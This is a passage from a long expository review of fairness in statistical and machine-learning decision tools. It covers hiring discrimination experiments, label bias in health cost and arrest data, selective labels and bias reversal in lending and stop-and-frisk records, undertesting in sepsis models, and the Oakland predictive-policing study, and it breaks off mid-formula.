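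A rough calculation from these figures, treating each application as independent, gives a white applicant without experience about a 14 per cent chance of an offer when there is one opening, and a Black applicant about 7 per cent. With eight openings, the gap widens, and their chances of at least one offer are about 70 and 45 per cent. With fifty, nearly everyone in both groups gets at least one offer. Bohren and colleagues also found that systemic discrimination in the second round of hiring was greatest in places with a middling number of openings. At the median, direct discrimination accounted for only about half of total discrimination.

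That half is a calculated figure, because the applicants were fictitious and nobody could follow them from a first job to a second. The managers' answers also may not match what firms do. The callback gaps are firmer evidence, because Bohren and colleagues measured them at real firms that did not know about the experiment.

The second experiment concerned gender, but it is relevant to any model that learns from written assessments. A language model wrote recommendation letters from résumés that were identical except for a male or female name. Its letters for men emphasized independence and leadership more, as researchers had previously found in letters written by people. Then 296 hiring managers each rated four candidates. Some saw a man with a letter written for a man, others a woman with that same letter (with the name and pronouns changed), and the rest a woman with a letter written for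 a woman.

Managers rated women with letters written for women lower than men with letters written for men, by 28.6 per cent of a standard deviation on likelihood of hiring and 31.4 per cent on expected wage. Changing only the name made little difference, so nearly all of the gap came from the letters. Real referees know the people they write about, so the effect of their letters could be larger or smaller.

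Telling decision-makers about past discrimination may not be enough to offset it. In an experiment in the earlier version of their paper, Bohren and colleagues gave some résumés with Black names less work experience, in line with the discrimination measured in a previous study. They told hiring managers exactly how this gap had arisen, but the managers still rated these résumés about a fifth of a standard deviation below those with white names. When experience was the same, ratings did not differ significantly by name.

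### Race as an attribute and race as a relation

All these calculations treat race as a column with two values. Hanna and colleagues object that algorithmic fairness researchers tend to treat race as a fixed personal attribute, as if the categories marked natural differences. They describe race as a relation between groups that institutions create and maintain, and think that reducing it to an attribute makes the structural causes of unfairness easy to overlook. Comparing error rates across the two values gives a researcher no particular reason to ask how lenders and schools came to treat those groups differently.

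Hanna and colleagues still want researchers to measure race. Benthall and Haynes had proposed replacing the official categories with "race-like" ones, inferred by an algorithm from patterns of segregation. Hanna and colleagues reply that people classify one another by race, and a substitute doesn't address that problem. Categories derived from housing may also be little use for studying courts or employers. And people would read the new categories as race anyway, just as customers of genetic testing companies read ancestry as race despite warnings from geneticists.

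Statisticians can take into account some of the criticism of studies that put self-reported race into a standard regression as a static variable. In response, *Structural Racism and Quantitative Causal Inference* (Graetz, Boen and Esposito, 2022) offers an alternative that breaks a racial gap in health into parts that arise over the course of people's lives.

Tang and colleagues propose that researchers also measure "social determinants", the conditions people share because of where they live or which institutions they use, such as school funding per pupil. A postcode may indicate such conditions, but it is not a social determinant because it is only an administrative label. They point out that a government can improve the schools or the air in an area, while nobody can improve its postcode. Researchers often lack the data to measure these conditions because the widely used Adult dataset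 contains no addresses, and addresses are removed from other datasets during processing.

Tang and colleagues model college admissions in a rich region and a poor one to show why considering race alone can mislead. Minority applicants are more concentrated in the poor region. The researchers assume that within each region, preparation does not depend on race. A preference based only on race would then favor a minority applicant from the rich region over a majority applicant from the poor region, even though the latter had worse schools. Tang and colleagues conclude that such corrections can create new structural injustice.

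Much of that conclusion follows from the assumption. If teachers in the rich region expect less of Black pupils, or Black families there have less wealth than their neighbours, race still affects preparation within the region, and measuring region alone would miss that effect. Tang and colleagues present the proposal as an addition to racial comparisons, and it works better that way than as a replacement.

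### Objections, and what a modeller could change

One objection is that racial gaps have many causes. Groups differ in average age, in where they live and in when their families came to the country, and the economist Thomas Sowell has long argued that such differences would produce unequal outcomes even without discrimination. Bohren and colleagues partly agree. A researcher who compares whole groups without any reference qualification counts every difference as discrimination, including some that arguably are not. It is also debatable whether to count people's own choices, such as not asking for a raise, when upbringing or social pressure influenced them.

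Bohren and colleagues propose that researchers state which decisions a study covers and measure only the discrimination that arises in those decisions. This makes a claim testable, but two careful researchers who choose different decisions can report different amounts of discrimination for the same gap. Writers on structural racism can add that some of the gap's other causes are related to race. For instance, where people live partly reflects decades of segregation.

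Measures of structural racism can also be circular. Suppose a researcher builds an index from racial gaps in employment, home ownership and imprisonment, and finds that it predicts racial gaps in health. This shows that some inequalities occur together, but not that racism caused any of them. *Structural racism theory, measurement, and methods*, a scoping review, includes advice to describe the historical process, who takes part in it, and who gains and loses before choosing a measure. That helps, but describing a plausible history doesn't test whether it caused the gaps. The iterated audit is a better answer because it could have shown a systemic gap of zero, if the hiring managers had ignored the wording of the letters.

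Perhaps the most awkward objection for a modeller is that the concept of structural racism does not identify what to change. A lender, for example, cannot undo redlining. Ghassemi and Nsoesie (2022), in *In medicine, how do we machine learn anything real?*, urge modellers to recognise, reduce or remove biases in health data from the start. *Towards better Data Science to address racial bias and health equity* lists questions to ask about any dataset, such as who collected it, who paid for it and which populations it leaves out. These questions are sensible, but a modeller could answer them all and still not know what to do next.

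Bohren and colleagues draw more useful distinctions here. If past discrimination makes a signal look worse for one group than it should, as with the arrest records in New Orleans, a decision-maker can correct for it by interpreting the same record differently for each group. If the signal is less informative for one group, as when earlier lenders gave its members few chances to build a credit history, no such correction will work, and the lender has to collect better information, perhaps from rent payments.

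If discrimination has reduced people's actual ability to repay, the lender could offer smaller loans or easier terms, but it can't control the causes. The first experiment suggests that a government might intervene at the first round of hiring, in places with a moderate number of job openings.

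## Labels that record something other than the outcome of interest

The lender in the running example could record the event it cared about, or something close to it. Often nobody records the event of interest, so developers train the model on something related that was recorded. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) lists several cases. An admissions algorithm at St George's Medical School learned from the school's earlier decisions and screened out women and racial minorities. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find fraudulent benefit claims, but its label covered all inaccurate claims, including those with honest mistakes.

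Label bias occurs when the gap between the label and the outcome of interest differs by group. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls the problem pervasive and notes that it can begin with a practical compromise over what to predict.

### What a calibrated score can hide

Call the recorded label Y, the outcome of interest Y\* and the features X. A trained model estimates P(Y = 1 | X), but the user wants P(Y\* = 1 | X). If the records miss some real events but never invent any, then within each group

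P(Y = 1 | X) = (1 − γ) × P(Y\* = 1 | X),

where γ is the share of real events that the records miss among people in that group with those features.

If γ is 0.5 for everyone, each score is half what it should be, but the ranking is right and the user can double the scores. If γ differs by group, as it did in the arrest example, the ranking can be wrong too, and a calibration test against Y will not reveal the error.

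The same thing happens when the label is an amount. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year on each chronic illness of a patient in group A, and $1,500 on each illness of a patient in group B. A model that predicts spending perfectly will give the same score, $6,000, to an A patient with three illnesses and a B patient with four. An auditor who compares predicted with actual spending will find no error.

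### Medical cost as a stand-in for illness

American health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the largest of these tools, the same one Eidelson mentions.

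The researchers had access to the tool's inputs, its scores and the label it was trained to predict, which outside researchers rarely get. The patients were in primary care at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The tool used one year's insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical cost in the next year. The claims data covered diagnoses, procedures, drugs, costs, age and sex, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

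| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 6,079 | 43,539 |
| Average number of active chronic illnesses | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Average yearly cost | $8,442 | $7,540 |
| Average score (percentile) | 52 | 50 |
| Chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile of the score | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Next year's cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Next year's cost in the top 5 per cent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

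The last two rows show that the score was close to calibrated for cost. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

On average, Black patients had 58 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients but cost only 12 per cent more. Among patients with the same number of illnesses, the health system spent $1,801 a year less on those who were Black. The average scores and costs in the table would not have revealed this gap. Both were slightly higher for Black patients, so a quick check might have suggested that the tool favoured them.

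All the patients had insurance, so a lack of cover cannot explain the spending gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may struggle to travel to a clinic or get time off work, that some doctors treat Black patients differently, and that some Black patients distrust doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to white doctors. They do not estimate how much each cause contributes to the gap.

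To see how much the gap in illness affected selection, the researchers simulated a programme without that gap. They swapped white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

That figure, often the one people remember from the study, came from the swaps, not from a working model. The swaps relied on patients' actual illnesses, which a model would have to predict, and they only replaced white patients with Black ones. Retraining gives a better idea of what a hospital could achieve.

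### Retraining on other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in the label, and none used race. One label was "avoidable" costs, which are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3 per cent of scores | Share of all active chronic illnesses in that group | Black share of that group |
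|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. As expected, the new model was worse at identifying expensive patients and better at identifying sick ones. A hospital that mainly wanted to save money might still prefer the model trained to predict cost. The manufacturer's choice of cost was also reasonable by the standards of its industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

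Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9 per cent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. With the same inputs and training process, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

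This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias in that tool. It is much weaker evidence about the industry, since it comes from one company that chose to cooperate. The industry's progress since 2019 was still under discussion in June 2026, when the health policy organisation KFF interviewed Obermeyer for the podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* To establish that progress, researchers would need to repeat the comparison of illness at equal scores on the tools hospitals use now.

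### How many hidden offences would overturn a fairness finding

Courts have no record of who reoffended without being arrested, whereas the hospital could compare costs with diagnoses. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) therefore calculated how many unrecorded reoffenders, whom they call "hidden recidivists", it would take to change a conclusion about a risk tool. To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that police arrest nobody by mistake and that all the hidden recidivists are white. The second assumption represents a world in which white offenders escape arrest more often than Black offenders.

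COMPAS passes the usual calibration tests for rearrest, but it would fail one of them for reoffending if 20 white defendants in Broward County were hidden recidivists, meaning they reoffended but were not rearrested. This is a worst case, which assumes that all 20 scored 8 out of 10, where the observed racial gap was already largest. If at most a tenth of the reoffenders at any score were hidden, it would take 30. On another common test, COMPAS could fail if 4 per cent of white defendants were hidden recidivists, and at 7 per cent it might fail however they were spread across the scores.

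These numbers are very small, but failing a significance test only means that a racial gap is detectable, and the gap may still be minor.

The same method tests a popular defence of COMPAS. Besides the higher false positive rate for Black defendants, ProPublica had found a higher false negative rate for white ones, and some people attributed both gaps to the higher rearrest rate among Black defendants. If that were the whole story, the gaps should disappear once the groups reoffend equally often. For that to be true in Broward County, 12 per cent of white defendants would have to be hidden recidivists. What happens to the error rates then depends on the scores these people had:

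- COMPAS missed 48 per cent of the white defendants whom police rearrested. If it gave low scores to more than 48 per cent of the hidden recidivists, its true false negative rate for white defendants would be even higher.
- It flagged 23 per cent of the white defendants whom police did not rearrest. If it flagged more than 23 per cent of the hidden recidivists, they would account for a disproportionate share of those apparent mistakes, and the true false positive rate would be lower.

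If COMPAS flagged between 23 and 52 per cent of the hidden recidivists, both racial gaps would be wider than ProPublica reported. Outside that range, one gap would shrink while the other grew.

Label bias can also make a model appear unfair. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk model from Pennsylvania sentencing records and found that it overestimated rearrest for white offenders. The model could still have been calibrated for reoffending if just 6.9 per cent of the white reoffenders had escaped arrest. In that case, lowering white offenders' scores to correct the overestimate would have introduced an error and widened the racial gap in predictions.

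### Arrests compared with recorded violence

How accurately arrests reflect racial differences in offending depends on who escapes arrest. For drug offences, the evidence suggests that white people escape arrest more often. This may not be true of violent crime. Earlier researchers compared the race of people arrested for violent crimes with the race of offenders as victims described them in a national survey, and the two roughly matched. Many people who validate risk tools therefore treat arrests for violence as the fairest label available, and Mayson's preference for predicting violent crime depends partly on whether they are right.

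*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined whether arrest is a valid proxy for offending, using police reports of individual incidents from 16 states between 2007 and 2016. The analysis covered about 3.5 million incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. The table gives the share of these incidents that led to an arrest.

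| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All of these | 56% | 42% |

For robbery and assault, police were much more likely to make an arrest when the offender was white, mostly because of where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89 per cent of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, 54 per cent led to an arrest and 57 per cent of the offenders were Black. Within each place, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had half of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and only 5 per cent of those with a white one, so the statewide arrest rate was 20 points higher for white offenders.

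Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations. Police may put less effort into solving crimes against Black victims, and people in heavily policed Black neighbourhoods may trust the police too little to help them. The records do not show which is right, because they contain nothing about effort and very little about cooperation. Different recording practices could also account for some of the variation.

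Whatever the reason, the pattern affects features as well as labels. One arrest for simple assault corresponds to about four recorded assaults in Memphis and two around Nashville. A tool that treated two people with the same record alike would therefore tend to underestimate risk in Memphis, and most of the people it underestimated there would be Black. In Mayson's New Orleans example, by contrast, a Black man's record overstated his risk. Both errors can occur, since police may arrest too readily for minor offences and also solve too few assaults. A label such as "any arrest" mixes the two errors, and nobody can tell from the label alone which is larger for a given defendant.

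Arrest data also can't be corrected with a single factor. When Fogliato and colleagues used regression to account for the circumstances of each crime, the association between race and arrest varied in size, and sometimes in direction, with the victim's race, the offender's age and the place. The data omit crimes that police never heard about, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police. So arrests may well match the victim survey on average, as the earlier research found, and still be a poor guide to offending in particular cities or for particular crimes.

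### When more information makes predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that adding a feature to a model can make its predictions worse when the label is biased. Developers usually include every feature they have because they expect useful ones to improve the predictions and useless ones to do no harm.

Their example is a tool that predicts rearrest from past arrests and might also use the defendant's neighbourhood. Imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one from a heavily policed neighbourhood and one from a lightly policed one. Where police watch closely, it takes fewer offences to collect three arrests. The person from the heavily policed neighbourhood has therefore probably offended less, and is less likely to offend again, but is still more likely to be arrested again. With invented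 figures, and equal numbers of people from each neighbourhood:

| People with the same arrest record | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reoffending | 50% | 60% |
| Share of reoffenders whom police detect | 50% | 25% |
| Chance of rearrest | 25% | 15% |
| Score with neighbourhood as a feature | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Score without it | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Adding neighbourhood improves the predictions of rearrest, so a developer who tested the model in the usual way would keep it. But adding it also ranks the two people in the wrong order of risk. The average squared error in predicting reoffending is 0.378 with neighbourhood and 0.370 without it. The difference is small because both models greatly underestimate reoffending, but a court that used the model with neighbourhood to detain the people with the highest scores would detain the wrong ones.

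The general result follows from expanding the squared error of a score S against the real outcome:

E[(S − Y\*)²] = E[S²] − 2E[S × Y\*] + E[Y\*²].

An extra feature spreads the scores out, which increases the first term. The second term can make up for this only if people with higher scores also tend to have higher values of Y\*. The third term is the same with or without the feature. So the simpler model does at least as well if, among people who are alike on the other features, the more detailed score has zero or negative correlation with the real outcome. When the score is linear in the new feature, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues reduce this to a rule that the model should exclude the feature if, with the others held fixed, its correlations with the label and the real outcome have opposite signs.

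Label errors that are random and unrelated to the features do not cause this problem, and extra information helps as usual.

A developer can compute the first correlation in the rule but not the second, which involves the unrecorded outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large American county. They trained one model on age and past arrests, and another that also used whether the arrest had happened in a heavily policed area. They had real data on rearrests but had to simulate reoffending. The simpler model was better when they assumed that, among people of the same age and record, those arrested in heavily policed areas offended less, but the model with location was better when they assumed that these people offended sufficiently more. They could not determine from the data which assumption was true.

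The hospital data include later illness, so models trained on them can be tested against patients' later health. Past medical cost is a suspect feature because, as Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) point out in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, a low past cost may mean that a patient could not afford care, and so may indicate unmet need where a model predicts low risk. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the data, released by Obermeyer and colleagues to protect patients' privacy, to train two models to predict future cost, one with all 150 features and the other with only the 128 that described current health. Whatever the size of the programme, the second model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic illnesses the next year, and selected more Black patients. Its label was still cost, so a developer who cannot replace a bad label may still be able to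 limit the damage by leaving out some features.

### Detecting a bad label

Coston proposes a statistical test for whether an algorithm is predicting something it should not. An auditor names one or more acceptable outcomes, such as grades or employment after graduation, and an impermissible one, such as race. The test adjusts the scores separately for each outcome, so that differences in base rates do not decide the result, then compares the average errors. The algorithm passes only if the data show that it predicts every acceptable outcome better than the impermissible one. When Coston applied the test to admissions, the algorithm passed with gender as the impermissible outcome but not with race. Failing is inconclusive, because the sample may be too small, but it gives developers a reason to reconsider what they are predicting before anyone uses the tool.

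Passing the test would be less informative in a case like the hospital's. Black and white patients there had almost the same average score, so the score probably predicted race poorly, and the tool might well have passed while misrepresenting who was sick. An auditor could instead name high cost as the impermissible outcome and illness as the acceptable one. That would address the problem, but it requires a measure of illness, and an auditor who has one can also directly compare how sick Black and white patients with equal scores are. Coston presents the test as a check on one kind of validity, for use alongside others.

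Adding more data with the same biased labels can make a model less fair. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* measured the effects of several data problems on standard datasets and found that even fairly weak label bias could make a model less fair than leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data would. The harm was greatest where other features revealed people's group, plausibly because the model can then learn the mistaken pattern for the disadvantaged group alone, without the other group's more accurate labels to dilute it.

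### When there is no better label

Changing the label is an attractive remedy where a better measure exists. The hospital already had the diagnoses it needed, and the new models required no special technique and no information about race. But the new label was also imperfect, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer chances to receive a diagnosis. If Black patients had less access to care, a count of diagnosed illnesses will understate their needs too, and the true gap at the 97th percentile may have been larger than 4.8 illnesses against 3.8. Blood test results depend less on a doctor's judgement, but they are also missing for patients who were never tested.

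The alternatives to arrest records as a measure of crime all have serious gaps. Police incident reports leave out unreported offences, and the national data do not identify offenders, so researchers cannot follow one person from release to a new offence. Some studies have asked people about their own offending, but these mostly surveyed young people in particular places, such as Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona. Their answers may not apply to older defendants or to people elsewhere.

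A narrower label can help a little. Police make arrests for rape much less often than for assault, so a tool that predicts arrest for any violent crime will tend to underestimate the danger from sex offenders. Tools that predict a single offence, such as violence against a partner, avoid mixing crimes with such different arrest rates, but they don't correct for differences between cities or groups in how often police solve that offence.

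Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the real outcome for a small sample, even one too small to train a model, and using it to check which features improve predictions. This is feasible for a few offences. Researchers have used mobile phone movement to estimate how fast people drive, and found that the number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after accounting for actual speeding. Nobody has a comparable measure of burglary or assault. A developer can still simulate the missing outcome under a range of assumptions and report which conclusions hold under all of them. But if a feature helps under some plausible assumptions and not under others, as may be the case for neighbourhood, the developer cannot decide whether to include it from arrest data alone and has to make a judgement about crime and policing.

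## Records that exist only because of earlier decisions

The lender in the running example lent to all 200 applicants and waited to see who defaulted. Real lenders refuse some people, and nobody finds out whether those people would have repaid. Similarly, a hospital learns whether a patient has an infection only if its doctors test for it, and an employer learns how well someone works only by hiring them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes how earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes, so the people with labels are not a random sample of the people the model will score.

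### How an approval standard changes the records

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans, and their recorded features are identical. A loan officer talks to each of them and learns things that never reach the database, such as the reason for a missed payment. The officer judges everyone's prospects correctly, and the groups do not differ:

| Officer's private judgement | Applicants in each group | Would default |
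|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40 | 2 (5%) |
| Middling | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| Weak | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Total | 100 | 20 (20%) |

Suppose that 20 per cent of applicants in each of two groups, A and B, would default if given a loan. Out of prejudice, a loan officer approves the strong and middling applicants from A but only the strong ones from B. The lender's records will then show 10 defaults on 80 loans to A (12.5 per cent) and 2 defaults on 40 loans to B (5 per cent).

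B looks safer than A because the officer treated 40 middling applicants from B unfairly. A model that uses group as a feature will score members of B at 0.05 and members of A at 0.125. If the lender has money for 100 loans, it will lend only to members of B, including the 20 weak applicants whom no officer would have approved.

Testing the model in the usual way would not reveal the mistake, because the held-out loans came from the same officer. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes this as a general obstacle to evaluating AI systems: the data come from the very decisions that the new system is supposed to improve. (Studies that compare bail algorithms with judges have to get round it too.)

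Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. In a lending example, one loan officer approves 90 per cent of applicants, another approves 70 per cent, and applicants are assigned to them at random. The model ranks the lenient officer's borrowers by risk and refuses the riskiest until only 70 per cent of that officer's applicants remain approved. The lender knows how all of those loans turned out, so it can compare their default rate with the stricter officer's. It still cannot tell whether the people refused by the lenient officer would have repaid.

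Another standard correction for a skewed sample is to give extra weight to approved applicants who resemble the refused ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that this often fails when past decisions determined which outcomes were recorded, even if the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. When every officer refuses a certain kind of applicant, the lender has no approved applicants of that kind to weight.

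### When prejudice makes a group look better

The lending example contradicts the common belief that a model trained on biased decisions will repeat the bias. In *Bias In, Bias Out? Evaluating the Folk Wisdom*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) proved a general version of the example, which they call bias reversal.

Take people in one group with the same recorded features, and let μ be the share of them who would repay. Let u be how much better or worse than μ a particular person's chances are, given what only the officer knows. The officer approves a member of A if μ + u is at least c, and a member of B if μ + u is at least c + τ, where τ measures the prejudice. Among approved members of B, the repayment rate is

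μ + E[u | u ≥ c + τ − μ].

A larger τ removes more of the low values of u, so the average of the rest rises or stays the same. The model's prediction for B therefore improves as the officer becomes more prejudiced. Its prediction for A does not change, because τ does not appear in A's formula.

The theorem compares B's scores under more and less prejudice. It does not show that B will end up ahead of A. If members of B really did default much more often, their scores could still be worse than A's. A favourable score may also be inaccurate, and in the example B's score was further from the truth than A's.

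Prejudice in police searches has the opposite effect, creating more records instead of fewer. If officers search white pedestrians only when they look very suspicious but search nearly every Black pedestrian, the Black people in the data will be close to a cross-section of Black pedestrians, and few will have been carrying contraband. A model trained on these records to predict whether a search finds contraband will rate Black pedestrians as lower risk than it would if police had applied the same standard to everyone.

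Everything depends on what the model predicts and who is in the data. With the numbers from the lending example:

| What the model predicts | People in the data | Group A | Group B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment | Approved applicants | 70/80 = 87.5% | 38/40 = 95% | B |
| The officer's approval | All applicants | 80/100 = 80% | 40/100 = 40% | A |
| Repayment, counting refused applicants as failures | All applicants | 70/100 = 70% | 38/100 = 38% | A |

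In the last two rows, the prejudice directly affects the label, and Rambachan and Roth prove that more of it can make the predictions worse for B but never better. The medical school algorithm that learned from earlier admissions decisions belongs in the middle row, as do many hiring tools. The same officer's files could therefore produce a model that favours either A or B, depending on which column the developer chose as the label.

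The reversal also needs several conditions, and some of them are demanding.

- The officer must know something useful that the data lack. If the database contained everything the officer knew, approved and refused people with the same features would have the same prospects, and the prejudice would not change the predictions at all.
- The prejudice must take the form of a higher standard, applied to sound judgements. Suppose instead that the officer cannot tell good risks from bad ones in B and approves 40 of its members at random. Eight of them will default, or 20 per cent, and B will look worse than A, although the officer refused just as many people.
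- The outcome must be recorded correctly for both groups. Police who plant evidence, or ignore it, break this condition.
- The model must be able to tell the groups apart, from a race column or from other features. A model that could not do so in the lending example would pool the 120 loans and give everyone a score of 0.10. When features reveal race only partly, the gap can move in either direction.

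The result still holds if the officer makes random mistakes, under a mild condition on how those mistakes are distributed. The same logic implies that if past officers favoured a group by applying a lower standard, that group will look worse in the records, so a model could penalise the beneficiaries of an affirmative action programme.

Rambachan and Roth tested this on records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, covering more than four million stops and 350,000 searches. They treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as the private information. They trained a model on half of the searches to estimate each person's chance of carrying contraband. In the other half, they deleted the outcomes of searches that an officer with a given degree of prejudice would not have made. Then they trained new models on the remaining data, without the stated reasons. The more prejudiced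 the simulated officers were, the fewer Black people the contraband model placed in the riskier half. That number rose with prejudice when models predicted the search itself or counted unsearched people as carrying nothing.

Rambachan and Roth wrote the prejudice into their simulation in the form their theorem assumes, so the simulation shows that the effect can appear in realistic data, but not that real officers behave this way. An employer who hires the wrong members of a group through ignorance leaves very different records from one who hires only its most outstanding members, and a developer who sees only the hires may be unable to tell which employer produced the records.

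### Untested patients counted as healthy

Many models that predict sepsis or hospital infections get their labels from laboratory tests, and developers commonly label untested patients as negative. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examines what happens when doctors test some groups less than others.

In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 patients with the same symptoms, and 100 patients in each group have a blood infection. Doctors test 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B, chosen at random, and find 60 infections in A and 40 in B. If untested patients are recorded as uninfected, a model trained on these records that can tell the groups apart will give risk scores of 6 per cent for A and 4 per cent for B, although the true rate is 10 per cent in both. If doctors then use the scores to decide whom to test, they will test even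 fewer people in B, and the next set of records will contain even fewer of B's infections.

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens use "disparate censorship" to mean a difference in overall testing rates between groups, and "undertesting" to mean a difference in testing between patients at equal risk. Undertesting can occur even when overall rates are equal. If one group's patients are sicker on average, testing the same share of each group may leave more of that group's illnesses undiscovered.

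Undertesting does not always make a model rank one group's patients less accurately than another's. If the groups have the same features and the same risks, the model cannot distinguish them, so it underestimates everyone's risk equally. When the features differ between groups but indicate the same risk in both, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens prove, under simplifying assumptions, that undertesting the lower-risk group causes no gap in ranking accuracy, though undertesting the higher-risk group can. The danger of a gap also grows when the same symptoms imply different risks, as they may for men and women with heart disease. A missed test does not make the label wrong if the patient was healthy.

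How large are the differences in practice? Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, compared emergency department visits by Black and white adults at two teaching hospitals, in Boston and in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They matched each visit by a Black patient with one by a white patient of the same age and sex who had the same complaint and the same urgency score. The figures for Boston were:

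| Test | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin (a sign of heart damage) | 17.2% | 19.3% |

Before matching, the gap in blood count testing was 9.1 points, so most of it came from differences in age, complaint and the other matched traits. The remaining gaps were small, and similar in Ann Arbor. Doctors tested Black patients more often for troponin. The blood culture gap matters most for sepsis models, because the definition of sepsis relies on that test. If infections were equally common and doctors chose whom to test at random, the records would contain about 8 per cent fewer infections among Black patients than among white ones. But the hospitals' data do not show which untested patients were ill, so the comparison cannot establish whether doctors tested too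 few Black patients or too many white ones.

Early COVID-19 testing allows a better check because researchers also measured antibodies in dialysis patients across the country. *Precision Public Health and Structural Racism in the United States* (Geneviève, Martani and colleagues, 2022) cites billing data suggesting that doctors offered tests less often to Black patients than to white patients with the same fever and cough. Testing centres were also mostly in wealthy, white neighbourhoods. Yet the antibody results showed that past infection was two to three times as common in Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods as in white ones. A model of outbreaks trained on test results would have missed some of this difference.

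One remedy is to train only on patients whom doctors tested. In the invented example this gives the right answer, since 60 of 600 and 40 of 400 are both 10 per cent. Chang and Wiens (2024) show in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* that this works in principle whenever testing depends only on the group and the recorded features. But it discards most of the data, and the resulting model may predict badly for the kinds of patients doctors rarely test. If doctors also act on unrecorded signs, such as how ill a patient looks, the selection problem from the lending example arises here too.

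Chang and Wiens propose keeping untested patients in the training data and giving them estimated labels. One model, trained at first on tested patients, predicts illness, and another predicts who gets a test. The illness model's predicted probability then replaces each untested patient's negative label. The illness model trains again on all patients, with a penalty if its predicted probability of illness, multiplied by the predicted probability of testing, does not fit the positive results in the records. These two steps repeat until the estimates settle.

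The researchers tested their method on 5,301 Black and white hospital patients. Because about 90 per cent of the patients had been tested for sepsis, the researchers could treat the recorded diagnoses as true, hide some of them according to simulated testing habits, and compare their method with the alternatives. Their method narrowed the gap in accuracy between the groups and ranked patients about as well as the others. However, it assumes that illness depends only on the recorded features and not on the group, and it cannot learn about a kind of patient whom doctors never test.

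### The Oakland simulation

Police officers record many crimes only because they were there to see them. When a police force uses a model based on those records to plan patrols, where officers went before affects where they are sent next.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use. They chose drug crime because a national health survey asks people about their drug use, which makes it possible to estimate use without police data. They combined the survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's census profile, to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as in the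 rest.

They then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to American police. It predicts the rate of crime in each square n at time t from past records alone:

rate in square n = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

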